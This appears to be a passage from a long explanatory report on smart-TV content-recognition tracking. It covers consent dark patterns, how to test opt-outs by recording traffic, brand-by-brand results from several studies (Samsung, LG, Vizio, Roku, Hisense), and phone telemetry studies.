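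Designs like these are common on the web. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020) used software to collect the consent notices that five leading suppliers had placed on the 10,000 most popular websites. The review also describes a separate manual check of 300 news sites, which found dark patterns on 297 of them. *Cookiescanner* (2023), which presents a tool for evaluating such notices, reports that 43% of the notices in that check made refusing harder than necessary and 45.3% used the layout to highlight or hide options. Some websites show the option to refuse only after the visitor clicks past the first screen, a practice that *Cookiescanner* links to a €150 million fine for Google. Most of the televisions above would do badly by the same standard, since their owners often have to click through several screens after setup to refuse.

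### Do low opt-out rates show that people do not mind?

Unless owners know about the ACR control and can refuse without much trouble or loss, a maker can't use a low opt-out rate to show that few of them object. The setup records cast doubt on whether owners can refuse this easily, and a small study by Consumer Reports casts doubt on whether they know about the control.

For Consumer Reports' *We Asked TV Owners to Find Their Privacy Settings. Here's What Happened*, an interviewer watched 16 volunteers click through screenshots of the TV platform they had at home. None had read a whole user agreement when setting up their TV. Samsung's was more than 8,000 words long, about half an hour's reading, and Roku's was 4,200. None had realised they could control any of the data collection, and they had trouble finding the controls even when the interviewer asked them to look. One LG owner, Vincent,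 wondered whether he could go back and "just uncheck all the data collection".

Sixteen volunteers cannot show how common this is across the country, but their answers show why someone might leave a setting alone without approving of it. One participant, Philip, believed that if he refused, he would lose the streaming services he had bought the television for. Another asked, "So what's the point of fighting it?" A few were untroubled, so the objection is right about some owners.

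The identity-theft experiment is a stronger reply. The groups should have wanted the plan about equally, yet nearly four times as many people accepted it under the aggressive design as under the plain one. Acceptance rates therefore depend on the screen's design as well as on what people want. For the same reason, privacy advocates can't claim that everyone who leaves ACR on secretly objects to it. To find out what owners want, a TV maker would have to offer "yes" and "no" as equally large buttons side by side, remove no features for either choice, and publish the results.

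Some invented figures show how far an opt-out rate can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 households own the same television and every one of them would refuse ACR if asked plainly:

1. 40% know that a setting exists, which leaves 400 households.
2. Half of those find it, which leaves 200.
3. 90% of those finish the process, which leaves 180.

If all owners object to a feature but only 18% opt out, the maker can still report that 82% of its customers kept it. An outsider who sees the 18% rate but doesn't know how many people reached the switch can conclude only that between 18% and 100% of owners object.

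By the same arithmetic, a simpler final step that nobody abandoned would raise the number of households covered from 180 to 200. Making the setting easy to find for everyone who looked for it would alone raise the number to 360, and telling every owner about the setting would alone raise it to 450. A plain question during setup would solve both problems and cover 900 households, even if one in ten still failed to finish.

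All of these figures are right only if the setting stops data collection on every television. If it worked on only half of them, the original figure of 180 households would fall to 90.

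## Recording a device's traffic with the setting on and off

Everything a television sends its maker crosses the home network, where a computer can record it. Most of the work in a traffic test is keeping everything except the privacy setting the same between the two recordings, because a software update, a different programme or a server fault can alter the traffic as much as the setting does.

### The test in nine steps

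For a television, the test runs as follows:

1. Reset the set to its factory state, so that no earlier choice carries over, and complete the setup with the setting on. Note the model, software version, country and date.
2. Give a computer a copy of all the set's traffic. Anselmi and colleagues used theirs as the Wi-Fi access point that the television joined, while Côté had a network switch copy the traffic to a second port. Start recording before the set powers on. A television looks up most of its servers by name in the first few seconds, and a recording that misses those lookups shows numeric addresses without names.
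3. Choose fixed content, such as one video file, and play it in every run. Otherwise a difference between two recordings may come from the programme.
4. List the viewing conditions to test, such as an aerial broadcast, a streaming app, a console on HDMI and the home screen. A setting may work in one and fail in another.
5. Go through the list with the setting on, and look for endpoints whose traffic changes with what is on screen.
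6. Repeat each condition several times, restarting the set between runs, to learn how much the traffic varies by itself.
7. Turn the setting off and change nothing else.
8. Repeat every condition as often as before. Then turn the setting back on. If the traffic returns, a server fault is an unlikely explanation for its absence.
9. Test again after every software update, because an update can change what the set sends or bring back the consent screens.

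Finding the right servers is the hardest part. Anselmi and colleagues knew of no official list of the servers that Samsung or LG use for automatic content recognition (ACR), so they had to work from clues such as a server's name and the regularity of its traffic. The best evidence is traffic that responds to the picture or sound, which is why *Watching the Watchers* played the same controlled content on every set.

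Changing one setting at a time matters because neighbouring switches can seem to do the same thing. *Hisense TV keeps tracking what you watch* (Markovic, 2026) describes how this misled Gabriel Werneck, a software engineer who examined a Hisense set sold in the UK. The set kept sending fingerprints after personalised adverts were switched off, and stopped only when Werneck withdrew consent to the "Enhanced Viewing Service". If he had refused everything at once, he would have seen the traffic stop without learning that the advertising switch had no effect on it.

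### The first audit of Samsung and LG

In 2024, Anselmi and colleagues published the first in-depth measurement of ACR traffic. They ran hour-long experiments on Samsung and LG sets in the UK and California, and automated nearly everything. They used smart plugs to switch the sets on, Android phones with a remote-control app to select what to play, and scripts to check that each experiment had run properly.

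The researchers used six viewing conditions and tested each one logged in and logged out, with tracking accepted and refused. That makes 24 combinations for each TV, or 96 across two brands in two countries. Even when they refused tracking, they accepted the terms of service and privacy policy, because they could not use most of the TVs' features otherwise.

The researchers measured the volume of traffic because encryption kept them from reading its contents. The table shows how many kilobytes each TV exchanged with its ACR servers in an hour, with an account logged in and tracking accepted. The Samsung figures include only traffic with the server that the researchers think receives the fingerprints.

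| What the set was showing | LG, UK | LG, US | Samsung, UK | Samsung, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast through an aerial | 4,760 | 4,583 | 441 | 184 |
| Laptop or console on HDMI | 4,297 | 4,125 | 205 | 149 |
| The maker's own streaming channels | 263 | 4,948 | 9 | 177 |
| Netflix or YouTube app | 264 | 215 | 9 | None recorded |
| Phone or laptop screen, mirrored over Wi-Fi | 266 | 240 | 30 | None recorded |
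| Home screen | 265 | 215 | None recorded | None recorded |

The LG set contacted its server every 15 seconds whatever was on screen. Each contact averaged about 20 kilobytes during a broadcast in the UK and about 1.1 kilobytes in a streaming app. The researchers suggest that the small contacts carried no fingerprints. A tester who counted contacts but ignored their size would have concluded that LG identifies Netflix programmes just as it does broadcasts.

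The Samsung TV sent data to Samsung's fingerprint server about once a minute. At the sampling rates in the manufacturers' documents, each batch would cover 1,500 samples on an LG TV and 120 on a Samsung.

The countries differ most clearly in the makers' own free, ad-supported streaming channels. While showing them, an American LG exchanged about 19 times as much data as a British one, and an American Samsung about 20 times as much as its British counterpart. Anselmi and colleagues think the makers may have different agreements with the companies that supply those channels. Privacy law also differs between the two countries, and the test could not separate the two explanations. A British recording is therefore poor evidence about an American set of the same brand.

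The sets also used different servers in each country. The American sets contacted servers in the United States. The British LG contacted Amsterdam, and the British Samsung contacted London, Amsterdam and New York, although the New York server seems from its name to handle log configuration.

According to one passage in the study, Samsung sent up to twice as much data as LG. But in the study's own UK totals, the LG exchanged over six times as much as the Samsung during a broadcast, even with all of Samsung's ACR servers counted. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between accepting and refusing, which matters most for an owner.

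After the researchers refused tracking, neither brand's TVs contacted any of the ACR servers in any viewing condition in either country, and no new ACR servers replaced them. Anselmi and colleagues concluded that the opt-outs worked, and their results were the best evidence available in 2024. Larger measurements from Northeastern University have since qualified that conclusion. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* lists Samsung among the brands whose TVs still sent ACR-like traffic after tracking was refused.

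In the 2024 tests, the researchers changed all the privacy options together. They showed that refusing everything stopped the traffic on the sets tested, but not which option was responsible. An LG owner who turns off only the viewing information agreement can infer that this probably stops the traffic, but the researchers did not test that setting alone.

The researchers also identified ACR servers by looking for "acr" in the name. This was a decent approach, because public blocking lists already classed those servers as trackers and their traffic was regular in a way that other advertising traffic was not. But the search for replacement servers after a refusal also depended on names, so the researchers would have missed a TV that began sending its fingerprints to a server called "metrics". They partly checked their choice of servers by seeing whether contact stopped after the opt-out, which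 is slightly circular because they were using those servers to test the opt-out. They warn that the method may not work for other makers' TVs.

### How much a silent recording proves

An LG TV uploads every 15 seconds, so you can tell when it stops without statistical analysis. A ten-minute gap would mean 40 missing uploads.

A TV that kept sending data at a much lower rate would be harder to detect. Suppose an LG TV continued at one hundredth of its usual rate, at random moments. A one-hour recording would contain 2.4 uploads on average, and about one recording in eleven would contain none. For a Samsung, which normally uploads once a minute, the average would be 0.6, and more than half of the one-hour recordings would contain none. A twelve-hour recording would have less than a one in a thousand chance of missing the traffic from either brand.

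Longer recordings help less than more runs in catching a setting that usually works but occasionally fails, for instance when the TV restarts without a network connection and misses the owner's stored choice. If a fraction *p* of all runs would contain an upload despite the refusal, the chance that *n* independent runs all contain no upload is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 30 runs and a failure rate of one in ten, this is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. So 30 runs without an upload make a failure rate of one in ten unlikely, but a rate of one in twenty would produce the same result about a fifth of the time.

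Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* clean runs, the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by *n*:

| Clean runs | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 48 | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

If each combination counts as one run, the first and third rows apply to the 2024 audit, because each set had 12 runs after refusal and the four sets had 48 in total. The tighter limit, from pooling all 48 runs, applies only if the four sets behaved alike, and the differences between countries are a reason to doubt that.

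Bringing the limit down to 1% would take 300 runs. These would occupy a television for twelve and a half days if each lasted an hour, but only about two days if each lasted ten minutes, which is still long enough for an LG to make 40 uploads per run. This is a strong reason to do many short runs, with a restart before each, plus a few long ones.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but thirty runs in one afternoon share a software version, a network and a time of day. If the TV uploads data only at three in the morning, all 30 runs will miss it, and so would another 300 afternoon runs. The calculation also doesn't cover other models, or the same model after an update.

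### What the recording can hide

Several things can make a recording misleading, and they leave different traces.

| What is happening | What the recording looks like | The mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The set sends fingerprints to a server that also handles updates or adverts | The known ACR server goes quiet and another gets slightly busier, or nothing visibly changes | The setting works, or nobody can tell |
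| The set saves fingerprints and sends them later | No uploads during viewing, then a burst overnight or at the next start | The setting works |
| The set sends something else to the same server, such as fault reports | Regular uploads continue after the refusal | The setting fails |
| An app on the set reports to its own company | Uploads to the app's servers continue | The television's setting fails |
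| The company receives the data and discards it | No change | The company is keeping the data |
| The company keeps what it received before the refusal | No uploads | The company no longer has the household's data |

Shared servers may explain why the TCL set's traffic in the RTINGS tests did not clearly change after a refusal. The recording is equally consistent with a setting that does nothing and with one that stops a small stream of data within a larger one. The Hisense that Werneck examined sends a 90-byte batch of fingerprints about every 2.7 seconds, or roughly 120 kilobytes an hour, not counting the identifiers and other details in each message. If TCL's fingerprints are close to that size, stopping them would hardly show on a graph of total traffic.

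Because fingerprints are small, a television could also store them and upload them later. At the Hisense rate, four hours of viewing would produce less than half a megabyte, which a television could hold in memory and send in a second or two. There is no sign that any of these makers does this, but a tester can check by recording traffic for several days, including nights when the television is in standby. The 2024 audit was not suited to finding overnight uploads because each run lasted one hour and ended with the television powered off.

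Owners who try this at home probably make the opposite mistake more often, blaming a setting for traffic it never covered. On Côté's Samsung TV, traffic to the ACR server appeared only when consent was given, while traffic to Netflix's logging server, which Samsung's switch does not cover, continued either way.

Uploads that continue to the ACR server are harder to interpret, because they could be fingerprints of what is playing or something else, such as fault reports. A tester can play a known film, then show a black, silent screen, and compare the uploads. Fingerprint uploads may shrink or stop during the black screen, while fault reports should change little. The comparison can suggest which explanation is more likely but can't prove it, because a TV could also send fingerprints of a black screen.

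A recording made in the home can't show what happens on the server. For Google's Web & App Activity switch, that became known only through a lawsuit.

### Reading the encrypted traffic

To read the contents of encrypted traffic, a tester has to intercept it between the device and the server. Testers usually install a digital certificate on the device so that it accepts their computer as the real server. The computer decrypts each message, saves a copy, encrypts it again and passes it on. Phone researchers use the same technique. On a television, it may require rooting (gaining full control of the operating system), and Anselmi and colleagues left decryption for future work.

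Werneck did both on the Hisense, between 21 and 23 November 2026. *Hisense TV sends what you watch to Nexxen* (2026), published by VPNLab, a site that reviews privacy tools, gives the fullest account of the method. About four times a second, a program on the set takes the last second of sound, divides it into 72 bands of pitch and reduces each band to one bit. The set sends ten of these readings in each 90-byte batch to Nexxen, an advertising technology company. Every message also contains an identifier that never changes, the time, the number of the input in use and the name of the app on screen. About every 12 seconds, the server reports whether it has recognised the content.

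An ordinary traffic test could have found the 2.7-second interval and perhaps the server, but not the fixed identifier or the name of the app, which do more than the fingerprint itself to turn the messages into one household's viewing history. Werneck also checked his understanding of the fingerprints by computing them from the soundtrack of an open-source film. According to Markovic, Werneck's results matched 88% of what the television produced.

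Decrypting is therefore worth the effort when a TV keeps sending traffic after the user opts out and the contents are in dispute, or when several kinds of data go to the same server. It adds little when the TV stops sending traffic, because there is nothing to decrypt. Finding out what the software still does without sending anything, and whether it might start sending again, requires examining the firmware, the software built into the TV.

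On the Hisense, Werneck found that after he withdrew consent, the recognition program kept running and reading the sound but stopped sending data. Withdrawing consent therefore ended collection, but with the program still running, an update or a re-ticked box could restart the uploads at once. Anselmi and colleagues propose auditing Recall, a Windows feature that analyses snapshots of the computer's screen, the way they audited televisions, but such an audit would not show what the software analysed without sending.

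Firmware code shows what a program can do, but a recording is needed to confirm what it did. Werneck concluded from the code that the Hisense would also fingerprint a console connected by HDMI, since the program reads the sound output whatever its source. He is probably right, as Hisense's American privacy notice for the service covers consoles and set-top boxes. But all his recordings came from a test video, so he did not observe this himself, although some news reports said he had.

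More seriously, TechSpot's *Here's how to stop Hisense smart TVs from spying on you* reported that Nexxen receives audio from the microphone, but the fingerprints came from the television's own sound output. Markovic says that a separate voice service keeps the microphone open, but that no outgoing traffic from that service appeared in the tests. An open microphone is a reasonable concern, but these traffic recordings do not show the television sending what people in the room said.

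The work also covers only one modified set running one version of the software. A rooted television may not behave exactly like an unmodified one, so it makes sense to record an unmodified set as well and compare the timing and volume of their traffic.

Even with this degree of access, Werneck's evidence that refusing works is weaker than his evidence about what the set sends. With consent withdrawn, he counted no outgoing packets during one minute on a menu screen. The set normally sends about 22 batches of fingerprints a minute, but only while there is sound, and a menu may be silent, so the lack of packets is not decisive. The better evidence is that the television closed its connection to Nexxen within about a second of his withdrawing consent. Werneck says the check needs repeating during playback, after a restart and after a firmware update.

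## Which televisions stopped sending viewing data

Werneck examined one Hisense television, and Anselmi and colleagues tested two brands. In October 2026, Ilgar Mammadov, Het Rutul Joshi, Daniel Dubois and David Choffnes of Northeastern University released *Watching the Watchers*, written for the proceedings of the 2027 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium. They tested 12 televisions from ten manufacturers, covering the eight operating systems that run about 95% of American smart TVs.

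Most of the televisions stopped contacting the suspected ACR servers once the researchers opted out. Samsung's traffic fell but did not stop. Sets running Roku's system kept sending traffic for Roku's own streaming channel. The opt-out setting made no difference on a Vizio.

### How the researchers picked out the ACR traffic

The researchers built a testbed that runs without anyone using a remote. A control machine sends the same video to every television through an HDMI converter, screen mirroring, or a modulator that converts the video into a signal for the aerial socket. The ten viewing scenarios also included streaming apps. The researchers ran each scenario with ACR on, then again after opting out through the television's own settings.

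Because the researchers controlled what was on screen, they could look for servers whose traffic changed with it. They then compared the traffic with those servers across scenarios and settings. Unlike the 2024 audit's search for "acr" in server names, this method could find a fingerprint server whose name doesn't indicate its purpose.

The method could also pick up the wrong servers, because traffic can vary with what is on screen for reasons other than content recognition. For example, a television might send a report when someone changes the input or a video stutters, and the number of these reports would also depend on what was playing. Comparing ten scenarios reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and Vizio's reply to the study relies on a similar objection.

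The team ran 5,943 experiments. If these were spread evenly, there were about 25 runs for each combination of television, scenario and setting, and about 248 runs on each television after the opt-out. By the rule of three, if a television sent no viewing data in 25 runs of one scenario, the opt-out is unlikely to fail more than 12% of the time in that scenario. With 248 such runs, it is unlikely to fail more than about 1.2% of the time on that television overall. The equivalent limit for a single television in the 2024 audit was about 25%.

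However, the number of runs is not evidence of how other models behave. The 12 televisions covered eight operating systems, so at least four of the systems were tested on only one set.

### Results by operating system

The RTINGS tests that Côté described had covered ten televisions, a monitor and four streaming devices. The table compares the two teams' results for the seven television systems that both tested.

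| System | *Watching the Watchers*, after opting out | Côté, after opting out |
|---|---|---|
| LG's webOS | Stopped | Stopped or changed sharply |
| Google TV on a Sony | Stopped | Stopped or changed sharply |
| VIDAA | Stopped | Unclear |
| Amazon's Fire TV | Stopped | Unclear |
| Samsung's Tizen | Fell but continued | Stopped or changed sharply |
| Roku OS | Continued for The Roku Channel | Unclear |
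| Vizio OS | No change | Unclear |

"Unclear" means Côté could not separate the ACR traffic from the rest, so those results neither support nor contradict the Northeastern findings. Seven of the ten televisions had unclear results, including a Hisense and a TCL that run Google TV. The Sony's good result does not apply to them, because the television brand, not Google, decides what ACR software to add.

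*Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*, which relays The Verge's account of the study, reports that while ACR was on, every television with ACR traffic scanned aerial broadcasts. All except the Google and Amazon sets also scanned the manufacturer's own streaming services, and ACR could also scan HDMI inputs. Other companies' apps, such as Netflix and YouTube, produced almost no ACR traffic, much as Anselmi and colleagues had found.

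Almost all the traffic with the suspected servers was encrypted, so the researchers could not confirm whether the traffic that remained after an opt-out was ACR data, or whether the companies processed or kept it. This matters most for Samsung and Vizio, because interpreting their results depends on what the remaining messages contained.

### What the Samsung might still be sending

After the opt-out, the remaining Samsung traffic appeared during aerial broadcasts, Samsung's own streaming channels and HDMI viewing, which is when automatic content recognition (ACR) normally works. If the traffic appeared only then, routine system maintenance is a poor explanation, since a television also needs it while playing Netflix.

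Samsung told The Verge that after an opt-out, the television immediately stops collecting new viewing data, and that Samsung deletes the ACR data it already holds. At least three explanations fit the recordings:

- The television stops sending fingerprints, but the recognition software still contacts its server when it would normally start work, perhaps to check whether it may run. Samsung's statement would then be accurate.
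- The television sends fewer fingerprints than before. The statement would be false.
- The television still sends some fingerprints, and Samsung discards them on arrival. Samsung might not call that collecting, but the data would still have left the house.

The fall in traffic suggests that the switch does something, but it helps little in choosing between these explanations, because each predicts less traffic or is compatible with it. Outsiders also cannot check whether the promised deletion happens, although the promise goes further than Roku's. Under Roku's ACR policy, the company keeps data it collected while the feature was on and may still share it with third parties.

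Samsung also told The Verge that its televisions do not capture or store "screenshots, screen recordings, or video recordings". But it writes in its privacy policies for Taiwan and Hong Kong that the television "transfers video snippets or TV tuner information" to work out what people watched. Both statements can be true if "video snippets" loosely means fingerprints, or if the policies cover different televisions from the ones Samsung described to The Verge.

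The data volumes that Anselmi and colleagues measured favour Samsung's answer, at least for the sets they tested. Their British Samsung set exchanged 441 kilobytes in an hour of broadcast television, or roughly 60 bytes per sample, which is too little for a picture. The total could still have included one small thumbnail a minute, so the figures do not rule out images altogether.

### Why two other tests found that Samsung's setting worked

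Most of the apparent conflict between Côté's captures and the Northeastern result comes from differences in what the televisions were playing. On Samsung's S95F, regular spikes of traffic to a server called "log-ingestion.samsungacr.com" vanished after the opt-out. RTINGS made both of the recordings it published for that comparison while the television played Netflix. The Northeastern researchers found almost no ACR traffic in Netflix even with the feature on, and according to The Verge, the traffic that remained after opting out occurred during other kinds of viewing.

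RTINGS also ran tests with HDMI devices, USB playback and consoles. But Côté summarized the Samsung, Sony and LG results by saying that the traffic "stopped or changed dramatically", so a Samsung TV may still send some data, though much less than before.

The Netflix spikes may not have carried fingerprints. The server's name suggests that it receives logs, and in the 2024 audit an American Samsung sent nothing to the suspected fingerprint server during Netflix or YouTube. Côté saw similar spikes on an LG G5 in the Netflix, YouTube and Plex apps, where the earlier audit had found frequent but very small contacts. The published Samsung graph is good evidence that the switch stops some data from being sent, but weaker evidence about what the television sends when its owner watches broadcasts through an aerial.

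Viewing conditions cannot explain the disagreement with the 2024 audit in the same way. Anselmi and colleagues tested aerial broadcasts, Samsung's own channels and HDMI, and saw no contact with the ACR servers after refusing. Several differences between the studies could account for this:

- **Servers.** The 2024 team would have missed Samsung's leftover traffic if it went to a server without "acr" in its name. The accounts of the newer study do not identify the server, so this remains a guess.
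- **Model and software.** The teams used different models at different times. Samsung may have changed how its software behaves after a refusal, and a different model may never have behaved like the older ones.
- **Number of runs.** The 2024 audit had only six runs after refusal on each Samsung in the three conditions that matter here. If the leftover traffic appeared in just one run out of ten, six runs would miss it about half the time. If it appeared in every run, six would have been plenty.
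- **The choice of settings.** Anselmi and colleagues changed all the privacy options together. If the Northeastern researchers changed only the ACR setting, some of the remaining traffic could belong to a different feature.

If the difference in servers explains the results, the 2024 televisions were also sending data and nobody noticed. A change of model or software is at least as likely an explanation. A researcher could test this by refusing tracking on one of the 2024 Samsungs, playing controlled content through the aerial socket and checking every server that responds. Until someone does, Samsung owners have good reason to think that opting out reduces the data their televisions send, but less reason to think that it stops the data completely.

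### Roku's exception for its own channel

The researchers tested two televisions running Roku OS, one made by Roku and one by TCL. On both, ACR still applied to The Roku Channel, Roku's streaming service, after the researchers opted out. According to Roku's policy, turning off Smart TV Experience, the company's name for ACR, does not affect data Roku collects when someone streams content over the internet.

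The setting therefore works as promised only for the television's inputs. It does not stop all identification of what is on screen, as an owner would ordinarily expect. TCL discloses this exception in its menus, but Roku's own set does not, so two people with the same operating system and the same switch can come away with different ideas of what the switch does.

The practical loss is probably small, because Roku runs The Roku Channel and can learn from its own servers which programmes it streams to a household, with or without ACR. For an owner who mainly uses an aerial or a games console, the Roku result is much better than being counted among the three failures suggests.

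### What Vizio's denial leaves unexplained

Opting out on the Vizio did not change its traffic with the suspected ACR servers. After The Verge published its report, a Vizio spokesperson said this traffic was not ACR data but routine operational data, such as diagnostics and performance.

That may be true, but ACR was on for half of the experiments, and its fingerprints must have gone somewhere. There are three possibilities:

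1. They went to a server that the researchers did not identify, and they stopped after the opt-out. Vizio's setting works, and the researchers were watching the wrong server.
2. They went to the suspected server as a small part of a larger flow of diagnostics. The opt-out stopped them, but the total hardly moved. The setting works here too.
3. They went to the suspected server and continued after the opt-out. The setting does nothing, or nothing that matters.

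The researchers chose servers that responded to what was on screen, which makes the first possibility less likely. The second is harder to rule out. If a television sent two megabytes of diagnostics an hour to the same server, stopping fingerprints at the rate Werneck measured would reduce the total by less than 6%, and ordinary variation could hide a drop that small.

Comparing the messages sent after the opt-out during a film with those sent during a black, silent screen would help decide between the second and third possibilities. Vizio could also settle the question by letting an independent tester decrypt the messages. No one can check the data from a general description in a press statement.

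The Northeastern team opted out through the settings, but the Vizio that RTINGS tested needed a full reset to opt out. The two televisions may therefore offer different ways to opt out, and the study's result may not apply to every Vizio now on sale.

Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. Techdirt wrote in a headline, which LampLighter (2026) reposted in *Study* on the discussion site Drudge Retort, that Vizio "simply ignores" opt-out requests. That treats the third possibility as established. Ofonagoro (2026) used more accurate wording in *Smart TV Privacy Settings May Not Stop Tracking Traffic, Researchers Find*. The suspicion is still serious for Vizio, which has been under an FTC order about viewing data since 2017 and is the only brand in the study whose opt-out had no visible effect.

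### A leak from over a million VIDAA televisions

VIDAA, the operating system on some Hisense, Toshiba and other sets, did well on the opt-out test, but the Northeastern researchers found a security flaw that let them receive ACR results from other people's televisions. In three hours, they collected data from more than a million sets.

Each message contained an audio fingerprint, the input in use and an identifier that the owner cannot reset. Werneck found the same three items when he decrypted messages from a Hisense television later in November.

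A fingerprint does not contain the programme's title, but anyone who can compute fingerprints from a known film, as Werneck did, can look for matches. An eavesdropper could then use the permanent identifier to track what one television shows over time. To link that television to a named household, the eavesdropper would need more information, such as its IP address or what a particular family was watching on one occasion.

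VIDAA confirmed the flaw and began requiring a login, but the messages were still unencrypted when The Verge published its report on 4 November. A login keeps strangers from subscribing to the stream, but anyone who can already see a household's traffic, such as its internet provider, can still read unencrypted messages.

Owners who had opted out were probably safe from this, since their televisions no longer sent the data. Refusing collection protects against leaks better than asking a company not to use or share the data, because the company never receives the fingerprints.

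### The accusations against LG

LG's ACR setting passed in all three sets of tests. However, in 2013 Jason Huntley, a British IT consultant, turned off "collection of watching info" on an LG television and published images indicating that the set still sent his viewing data to LG, according to BGR's *4 Times Smart TVs Were Accused Of Collecting User Data Without Consent*.

A newer dispute about what else LG's televisions do began in September 2026 with an investigation by Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware. According to Techdirt, the channel alleged that LG sets probe the home network and listen to the room even when they seem to be off, and that they stored some voice commands as plain text and uploaded them. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* also quotes a headline figure of "216,000 spy TVs". LG denies the allegations.

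These claims need different kinds of evidence, and only one of them amounts to collection.

| Accusation | What a tester would need | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| The set looks for other devices on the home network | A recording of traffic inside the home | Sensing, unless the results go to LG |
| The microphone works while the set seems off | Access to the software running on the set | Sensing |
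| The set keeps voice commands as readable text | Access to its memory | Storage on the device |
| The set uploads voice commands | A recording of the upload, with the contents decrypted | Collection |
| 216,000 sets do these things | Tests on many models and software versions, plus a count of sets | How widespread the behaviour is |

The Portuguese technology site TEK Notícias objected that LG's reply did not directly explain tests involving audio storage while the televisions were offline, or certain named security vulnerabilities in webOS. An offline television cannot upload anything, so finding audio on one shows that the television stored it, not that LG received it. The television could still upload the audio after reconnecting. To check, a tester could reconnect it, record what it sends over the next few hours, and see whether the stored files are gone.

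The figure of 216,000 must be an inference, since nobody examined that many televisions. The inference could be sound if the sets share a model and software version. But if the figure only counts LG televisions that could in principle behave this way, "spy TVs" is a poor name for them.

As with the Hisense, microphone recordings are separate from ACR, so LG could be right about one and wrong about the other. LG told The Verge that its ACR makes fingerprints from sound inside the television and captures no images. In the tests, the opt-out stopped the ACR traffic.

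Citizens Voice, a Portuguese consumer association, has asked the courts to investigate and to compare LG's statement with the findings in TEK Notícias. It wants some televisions taken off sale and others updated. A court could order LG to explain what the stored audio was for. Gamers Nexus cannot require LG to answer, and the purpose would not appear in a traffic recording.

### Tracking that the ACR setting never covers

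An ACR opt-out applies only to the television's ACR software. It does not affect the data that streaming apps send to their own companies, as the Netflix traffic on Côté's Samsung showed.

The operating system can also collect data. Google's television system may have no ACR of its own, but according to Consumer Reports, Google still collects data from sets that run it, and owners who want the smart features cannot opt out of Google's policies during setup. Apple told The Verge that its Apple TV 4K box does not use ACR, but according to its privacy disclosures, the company collects information, with permission, about what people watch in its TV app and in other companies' video apps connected to it. On NVIDIA's Shield, a streaming box that runs Google's system, Côté had to accept both companies' terms, and the setup offered no single choice about viewing data.

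"No ACR" means only that the television isn't identifying what is on screen by recognising the picture. A company that runs the operating system or the app can often learn the title directly.

In *Watching You Watch* (2019), Hooman Mohajeri Moghaddam and other Princeton researchers studied tracking in more than 2,000 apps on Roku and Amazon Fire TV. Their software installed each app, moved through its menus to start a video, and recorded the traffic, decrypting what it could. They found known trackers in 69% of the Roku apps and 89% of the Fire TV apps. Some apps also sent serial numbers or the name of the home's Wi-Fi network, at times without encryption.

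Tom's Guide's *New Studies Reveal How Smart TVs Spy on You* covers that study and one by Northeastern and Imperial College London, which compared televisions with other connected devices. Video doorbells and security cameras sent more information overall, but televisions had the largest share of communication with third parties. The researchers thought this communication was probably for customising content.

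The Princeton team also tested two settings meant to limit this tracking, Roku's "Limit Ad Tracking" and Amazon's option to turn off interest-based adverts. Neither changed the number of trackers that the channels contacted. Roku's setting stopped all 390 leaks of the advertising ID that the team had counted, but just as many channels sent the device's serial number. Because a serial number is permanent, those channels could still recognise a household that had asked for less tracking. The study is now seven years old, and Roku and Amazon may have restricted access to serial numbers since, but testing the ACR switch on a current television would not show whether they have.

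## Testing phones after the owner has declined

No outsider had read the traffic that Vizio's televisions sent after an opt-out, so Vizio could describe it as routine diagnostics. On a phone, researchers can often decrypt the traffic and see what each message contains, but working out who is collecting the data is harder. The maker of the operating system collects data through the system and its built-in apps. Each app the owner installs can also collect data for its developer and for the analytics and advertising firms whose code it contains. A setting that limits collection by the operating system's maker usually has no effect on collection through installed apps, and vice versa.

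### How researchers read a phone's messages

Douglas Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, has published a series of phone tests since 2021 that follow much the same procedure:

1. Root the phone, which on an iPhone is called jailbreaking, to bypass the checks that system programs use to confirm a server's identity.
2. Reset the phone and set it up as a "privacy-conscious but busy/non-technical user" would, declining whenever it asks to share data and leaving other settings alone.
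3. Connect it to a Wi-Fi access point that intercepts and decrypts its traffic.
4. Leave the phone idle for a day or more, then do something ordinary, such as signing in to the app store.
5. Decode the messages, which often consist of numbered values without names, and work out from the phone's software what each value means.

Mistakes in the last step are easy to miss. Leith (2026), in *Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple*, asked two leading AI models to reconstruct 17 of Apple's message formats, and each got only three entirely right. Some of the errors produced plausible but wrong values, such as a yes or no in place of a count of photos. Leith instead had one of the models write a decoding program, which he could check against formats whose contents he already knew.

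The method also limits researchers to old iPhones, because no public jailbreak exists for recent ones. Leith's 2026 tests used an iPhone 8 with iOS 16.7.11, although iOS 27 was already out. He found that all 739 message fields he had seen in location traffic still exist, unchanged, in iOS 27. Newer iPhones can therefore send the same data, but this doesn't prove that they do.

### What Apple and Google received in 2021

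*Mobile Handset Privacy* (Leith, 2021) compares an iPhone 8 running iOS 13.6.1 with a Google Pixel 2 running Android 10, with analytics sharing turned off on both.

| | iPhone | Pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between connections when idle | 264 seconds | 255 seconds |
| Data sent in the first ten minutes | 42 kilobytes | About 1 megabyte |
| Data sent in 12 idle hours | 52 kilobytes | About 1 megabyte |
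| Serial numbers of the phone and SIM card, phone number | Sent | Sent |
| IMEI, which identifies the handset to mobile networks | Sent | Sent |
| Wi-Fi addresses of nearby devices | Sent | Not sent |

Both phones still sent telemetry after the owner declined. They also sent their makers data from apps that nobody had opened, including Siri and Safari on the iPhone and YouTube and Chrome on the Pixel. An idle phone contacts its maker every four and a half minutes, or about 320 times a day, and each contact reveals an IP address and therefore a rough location.

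Google disputed the volumes, calling them "off by an order of magnitude" in a statement that Sharma quotes in *Google is taking far more data from your Android devices than you may think*. Leith followed up and learned that Google's measurements included the addressing and acknowledgement data that accompany any internet message, while he had counted only the contents. His count is the better measure for judging privacy. His national totals contain a mistake, though. The paper gives 5.8 gigabytes every 12 hours for all American iPhones and 1.3 terabytes for Android phones, but its per-phone figures imply about 5.9 terabytes and 129 terabytes. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison between the two handsets.

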